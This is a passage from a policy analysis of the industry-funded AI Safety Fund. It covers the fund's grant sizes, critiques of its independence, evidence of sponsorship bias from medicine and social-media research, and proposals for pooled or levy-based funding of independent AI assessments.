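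The criticism about money applies only weakly to the AI Safety Fund. Its average second-round grant was $473,000, nearly five times OpenAI's maximum and enough for a small team to do serious work for a year. The criticism about withheld resources is harder to dismiss. Nemesys Insights, the grantee that built the bacterial benchmark, had no access to a model without its guardrails, and a larger grant would not have provided it.

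Matias and Epps propose that AI companies give 3–5% of their annual research budgets to independent safety science, an idea they credit to the scholar Alondra Nelson. It follows the Human Genome Project, which set aside a similar share for ethical, legal and social research. A fund of $12 million would be 3% of a $400 million research budget. Anthropic alone spent more than 20 times that budget on compute and infrastructure in six months. Not all of that spending was for research, but the four companies' combined research budgets must be many times $400 million a year. The formula would therefore produce a much larger fund and renew it annually.

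The cost of using AI may limit what the grants can fund more than researchers' pay does. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. At that rate, one person would exhaust the average second-round grant in 197 days and the largest permitted grant, $600,000, in 250 days, roughly a working year, with nothing left for salaries. Outside researchers don't need that much AI for every project. Writing a benchmark mostly takes experts' time, and running it once on a few models is cheap. But automated red teaming and tests of AI agents can require a great many model runs, and the second round included both. Free access to models, such as OpenAI provides to grantees of Schmidt Sciences, would let each grant fund more research at little cost to the developers.

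### Can small grants still matter?

When the companies announced the fund in 2023, a commenter on an online AI safety forum called it better than nothing, tentatively expecting most of the money to be well spent but thinking the fund too small to be a big deal. Three years later, this still seems right about the fund as a whole. It has announced 23 grants, and because other funders have grown, it is less important than it looked then.

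The best argument for a more favourable view is the Virology Capabilities Test, which came out of a funding round of only $4 million. Benchmarks suit a small fund because one team pays to write the questions and everyone else can reuse them. The fund can't take full credit, since SecureBio had other donors, but competing companies have adopted the test, and few grants of any size lead to that.

EA Funds' general case for small grants fits this record. It argues that most early grants achieve little, but an occasional great success makes up for the rest. It also says that a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot project happens. On this basis, EA Funds is starting a successor to the Long-Term Future Fund with only about $1 million, and says it could use several times more. The argument is weaker for the AI Safety Fund, which has made 23 fairly large grants, while the Long-Term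 Future Fund made over 820 small ones. With so few grants, one widely used test may be as much as anyone should expect, and it would be unwise to assume that the next 23 would produce another.

Some kinds of scrutiny also cost too much for grants of this size. Even the 153-participant laboratory study that the Forum paid for separately was too small to settle its main question. One-year grants of under $600,000 will tend to produce benchmarks and short experiments, even if the fund's reviewers would prefer something more ambitious.

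More money could change that, but no donor has publicly added any since 2023. The Frontier Model Forum lists no new supporters in its 2024–25 annual report. The companies have put new money into outside research elsewhere, including OpenAI's $7.5 million for the Alignment Project. With at most $2.8 million left, the AI Safety Fund could afford about six more grants of the second round's average size.

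## Can industry money pay for scrutiny of the industry?

Some critics care more about where the money comes from than how much there is, and would still object if the four companies refilled the AI Safety Fund. Most of them write about the Frontier Model Forum or industry-funded research in general rather than the fund itself, and not all of their arguments apply to it.

### The case for separate funding

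The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), a non-profit that makes grants to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, is one of the few critics to name the AI Safety Fund. ARM Fund's *The case for independent AI safety funding* gives four reasons researchers also need a funder separate from the developers.

The ARM Fund launched in December 2023, two months after the companies announced their fund, and it invites large donations, according to its *Reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI*. It stands to lose donations if donors believe that industry money is enough, which is a reason to check its arguments against the AI Safety Fund's record.

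Its main argument is that developers, because they answer to investors who want fast progress, have reason to prefer safety solutions that help their finances, including regulation that suits them. They also have reason to play down risks or overstate their ability to control them. The Virology Capabilities Test is a counterexample, since it made a risk from the funders' products look larger. The fund's restriction to technical research fits the argument better.

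The ARM Fund also wants a wider range of viewpoints. Developers already have a strong influence on public discussion of AI risk, and outside researchers may find it easier to call a company irresponsible. The AI Safety Fund's written promise about critical views addressed part of this problem, but a researcher who hopes for a second grant may still soften a paper without being asked.

On methods, the ARM Fund argues that developers favour research that suits their strengths, and it cites the AI Safety Fund's focus on red teaming and tests for dangerous capabilities. It lists alignment theory and adversarial robustness (a system's ability to withstand inputs designed to make it fail) among the neglected subjects. The AI Safety Fund's second round was a little broader than this suggests. It included work on how AI agents interact, and FAR.AI's project on attackers is probably close to adversarial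 robustness. No project appears to be about alignment theory.

The last argument is that companies pay established researchers and do little to train newcomers. All 11 recipients in the second round were organisations, although individuals could apply. This is a fair complaint about a gap in funding, but it has little to do with independence, because an independent fund could have the same gap.

None of this implies that the AI Safety Fund should close. The ARM Fund wants another funder alongside the AI Safety Fund, as did the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which has since closed. *A qualitative case for LTFF* lists balancing the influence of AI companies among the LTFF's purposes.

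### The Forum as self-regulation

Critics of the Forum have mostly treated it as a case of self-regulation, in which an industry sets and enforces its own rules. Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI and Google Form New Group to Self-Regulate Their AI*, a report on the Forum's launch in 2023, had the subheading "Because self-regulation always goes so well!" In Marketplace's *Should the AI makers also be the AI regulators* (2023), Rumman Chowdhury, who formerly led Twitter's work on the ethics of machine learning, agreed that the technology industry had a poor record of overseeing itself. She suggested building on earlier experiments, such as the Oversight Board that reviews Meta's content decisions, before accepting that companies could regulate themselves.

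Mark Fagan, who teaches at Harvard and has written a book on lobbying, expected lawmakers to treat the Forum cautiously but still use it. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be*, quoted him as saying that companies approach policymakers on behalf of their shareholders. But Fagan thought policymakers, who have the power to make the rules, were responsible for preventing undue influence.

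By 2026 the complaint had shifted from the Forum's motives to its lack of power. In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026), a law student at Harvard, calls the Forum a "proto-SRO", an early form of the self-regulatory organisations that write binding rules for American finance under government supervision. The Forum has no legal authority, no government overseer and no way to make a company join, so competition can undo its members' promises. Thomas points out that Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new models, citing its competitors' progress, and that OpenAI cut the time it spent testing models before release.

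A commenter on an online AI safety forum had a more basic difficulty, which was finding out what the Forum amounted to. The commenter asked:

- how many full-time staff it had and whom they answered to
- how many employees of the member companies worked on Forum business
- what its budget was and who sat on its board
- whether the AI Safety Fund would have existed without it
- what its workshops and other activities had achieved

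When questioned, the writer who had urged readers to support the Forum conceded that this went too far without more independent evidence that the Forum was effective.

The Frontier Model Forum's annual report answers about half of these questions. It names the board and gives operating revenue ($2 million, then $3 million) and the share of spending that went on administration (between 35% and 42%). It also lists activities, including meetings of biosafety experts every two months and a March 2025 agreement among members to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. It does not give the number of staff, either at the Forum or on loan from members, and it offers little evidence of what the activities changed. It is probably impossible to know whether the companies would have created the fund anyway, though they announced it only three months after announcing the Forum.

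The fund sets no rules, so it is not strictly self-regulation, but these criticisms became more relevant to it in 2025, when the Forum took over its management.

### Sponsorship bias in other fields

Medicine has the best evidence on whether a sponsor's money affects research. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combined 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Together, the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

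Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The evidence on side effects came from only four papers and was too imprecise to show whether sponsored and independent studies differed.

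On the usual quality checks, the sponsored studies were similar to the others in how they assigned patients and followed them up, and better at keeping participants and researchers unaware of who was receiving which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their results less often. The Cochrane reviewers inferred a bias that standard quality checks miss. Lisa Bero, the senior author, called this "definitive evidence" in Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017). That is stronger than the review's own ratings, which were moderate quality for the evidence on results and low quality for the evidence on conclusions. Companies may also sponsor trials of products they already expect to work.

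Mixed funding may reduce the effect. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena et al., 2023) found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials that industry paid for alone and 80% of those it paid for with others. The AI Safety Fund also mixes company and philanthropic money. But 80% is still high, and the gap may arise because companies choose to fund alone the trials they most expect to succeed.

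The pattern does not appear everywhere. Aaron Carroll's *It's the systematic review everyone who writes about food has been waiting for* describes a review of nutrition research in which industry-sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions more often, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Research on social media is a closer comparison, because two of the fund's founders, Google and Microsoft, are among the companies involved. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) checked 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for authors who had recently worked for, collaborated with or received funding from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They found such ties in 49% of the papers, but only 20% disclosed any. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had ties that the journals' rules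 covered.

Industry ties were unusually common in papers on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in papers on the dynamics of the platforms. They were about as common in papers on mental health, an awkward subject for the companies, as in the whole sample. Bak-Coleman and colleagues could not tell whether the money had changed researchers' interests or had gone to people whose interests already suited the companies. They did not test whether the findings favoured the companies.

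Readers can take a sponsor's influence into account only if they know who the sponsor is. Most of the AI Safety Fund's first-round recipients are still unnamed, so readers depend on those researchers to disclose their grants.

### Bias without interference

A sponsor can bias a body of research through its choice of whom to fund, without altering any results. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) calls this process industrial selection. Honest researchers differ in their methods and interests, and a company funds those whose approach tends to produce convenient findings, without interfering in their work. With more money, these researchers publish more, win promotion and become the editors and reviewers who judge others' work. This happened in research on heart-rhythm drugs, where pharmaceutical companies funded scientists whose methods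 tended to produce favourable findings about the drugs' safety and effectiveness.

The choice of question can have the same effect. Coca-Cola paid for research linking obesity to lack of exercise, and tobacco companies promoted research linking lung cancer to asbestos. The links were real, but the research drew attention away from the sponsors' own products. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that technology companies have similarly encouraged research on users' behaviour instead of platform design.

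The AI Safety Fund could have a similar effect even if every grantee does excellent work. Most of the second-round projects are about misuse. If they all succeed, governments will know much more about what a criminal could do with a model, but they won't have learned how a company decides to release one. The parallel with social media is imperfect, though. A study of why people share false headlines can shift blame to users, whereas a test showing that a model gives expert help with viruses exposes a fault that its developer has to fix.

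The medical figures do not apply directly to AI either. A drug company nearly always wants its trial to succeed, while a high score on a dangerous-capability test makes an AI developer's model look both more capable and more dangerous. Other researchers can also rerun a published benchmark on a public model far more cheaply than they could repeat a drug trial. But AI developers control access to their models, much as social media companies control their data. No one appears to have measured whether developer-funded safety research favors developers, and the fund's 23 grants would be too few to show whether it does.

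### What the defenders can say

The obvious defence of industry funding is that developers have the money, models and expert staff that the research needs. Fagan told Confino that regulators "will always be behind" people who know how a system was built. Even Bak-Coleman and colleagues oppose a complete separation between companies and universities, because collaboration can give researchers data they could not get elsewhere. When OpenAI announced its grant to the Alignment Project, it argued that no single organisation can make advanced AI safe and that some ideas are better pursued outside the leading companies.

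This is a good argument for making the companies contribute, but a weaker one for letting them run the fund. They could pay, lend experts and open their models to researchers someone else had chosen. Their involvement has not guaranteed access either, since Nemesys Insights could not test a model without its guardrails.

Pooling the money is a better defence. A researcher under contract to one developer can lose all of that funding by displeasing the company, whereas a shared fund has other donors. Pooling protects researchers most when a finding hurts one company and its rivals have no reason to object, and least when every company would dislike the result, such as evidence for a costly legal requirement.

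The Frontier Model Forum also states that it does not lobby. Fagan defines lobbying broadly, so that any attempt by an organisation to influence policymaking can count. The Forum held an event on aligning safety standards during the Paris AI summit in February 2025, which might meet that definition even if the Forum did not ask for any particular law. Whether or not the Forum lobbies, the policy staff on its board have an interest in which research reaches legislators.

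Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, does not appear to have answered these criticisms directly in public. In his letter in the Forum's annual report, he thanks partners in academia, civil society and government and describes the year's progress, but does not discuss the fund's independence.

### A recent parallel

Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates films, games and apps for parents, faced the same objection when it launched the Youth AI Safety Institute in May 2026. The institute tests AI products that children use. Duffy's CNN report, *Child safety lab launching 'independent crash testing' for AI tools*, puts its annual budget at $20 million, more than the AI Safety Fund has had in three years. Its backers include Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation, Pinterest and philanthropists, and the institute acknowledges on its website that some funders make products it tests.

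Common Sense Media (2026) promised that the institute alone would control its standards, evaluations and publications. Its conflict-of-interest policy bars current employees and affiliates of funders from the board of advisers. The AI Safety Fund's advisory committee, by contrast, was to include experts from AI companies.

In *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*, Hendrix (2026) asked Bruce Reed, who leads Common Sense Media's AI work, about the conflict of interest. Reed said that the companies had no say in the tests or in publication, and that companies already yelled at his organisation about its ratings. Common Sense Media had rated ChatGPT-5 "high risk" and Claude "moderate risk", and their makers or an affiliated foundation now fund the institute. Those ratings came before the institute launched, so they are better evidence of Common Sense Media's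 habits than of how the institute will treat its donors.

### A pooled fund for assessments

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that the industry keep funding assessments but no longer choose who carries them out. They are fellows at the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI, two non-profits concerned with AI risk. They cite as a warning Enron, the energy company that collapsed in the early 2000s. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was earning millions from Enron in consulting fees and overlooked signs of fraud.

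Under Koivula and Tlaie's plan, developers would pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which the Forum could start by expanding the AI Safety Fund. The new fund would choose and pay the assessors, so developers could not hire lenient ones or dismiss strict ones. An independent non-profit would run it, with advice from industry and civil society. Koivula and Tlaie cite the Meridian Institute's original role as a precedent, though Meridian had announced its closure before they published.

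The proposed fund would set minimum qualifications for assessors and move them to a different company after a fixed period, as Britain requires for the auditors of listed companies. Assessors would also have a protected way to report interference. These rules go further than any the AI Safety Fund has published, partly because an assessor who examines the same company repeatedly has more to lose than a researcher with a one-year grant.

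Koivula and Tlaie suggest, as an example, that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital expenditure on general-purpose AI. For companies spending $19 billion to $100 billion, that came to roughly $10 million to $50 million each, about what large American companies pay for a financial audit. Spending has grown since. Alphabet may spend $205 billion in 2026, and at the same rate it would contribute about $100 million that year, more than eight times the AI Safety Fund's total. That is an upper bound, because not all of Alphabet's capital expenditure is for AI.

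The formula works badly for companies that rent their computers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. They would owe little on capital expenditure, although they build some of the models that most need assessment. Charging the same rate on rented computing as well would fix this. Anthropic would have owed about $4.5 million on its $8.9 billion of compute and infrastructure costs in the first half of 2026.

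A larger problem is that the plan depends on companies agreeing to pay. Koivula and Tlaie want protection for assessors and penalties for companies that retaliate, but a voluntary fund could do little if a company stopped contributing and refused access to its models.

### Who can cut off the money

Any funder can withdraw its money, and the risk to independence depends largely on whether the research is about that funder.

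| Source | Who can cut it off | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with one developer | The developer | The terms of the contract |
| Voluntary pooled fund | Each donor, for its own share | Other donors can continue |
| Compulsory levy | Legislators or the supervising agency | A company cannot opt out alone |
| Government grants | The government of the day | Budget law and existing agreements |
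| Philanthropy | The donor | Other donors can step in |

A compulsory levy gives the companies the least control over payment. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers, funds its $1.3 billion budget with industry fees. Brokers must belong to it to trade securities, so a firm cannot leave because it resents an investigation. Thomas proposes a similar body for AI, in which the Forum would write rules and a new federal agency could overrule it. The fees would pay for regulation, but Congress could require that some of the money go to outside research.

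The companies could still influence such a body. Under Thomas's plan, each member would have a board seat, alongside independent directors approved by the agency. He accepts that industry capture is a real danger, especially with perhaps a dozen powerful members instead of FINRA's 3,000. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body in July 2026. A related worry, raised on a Lawfare podcast, is that other countries might not trust an industry-funded institution based in the United States.

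Government grants remove the companies' direct control but expose researchers to politics. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that the US government has been reducing or ending support for research on social media, especially misinformation. Philanthropists can change their minds too, and some have their own ties to the industry.

Having several funders may therefore matter more to a researcher than finding a perfect one. A laboratory with two or three independent funders can publish a result that offends one of them and still pay its staff. Even Coefficient Giving has welcomed smaller funds that make their own decisions about AI safety.
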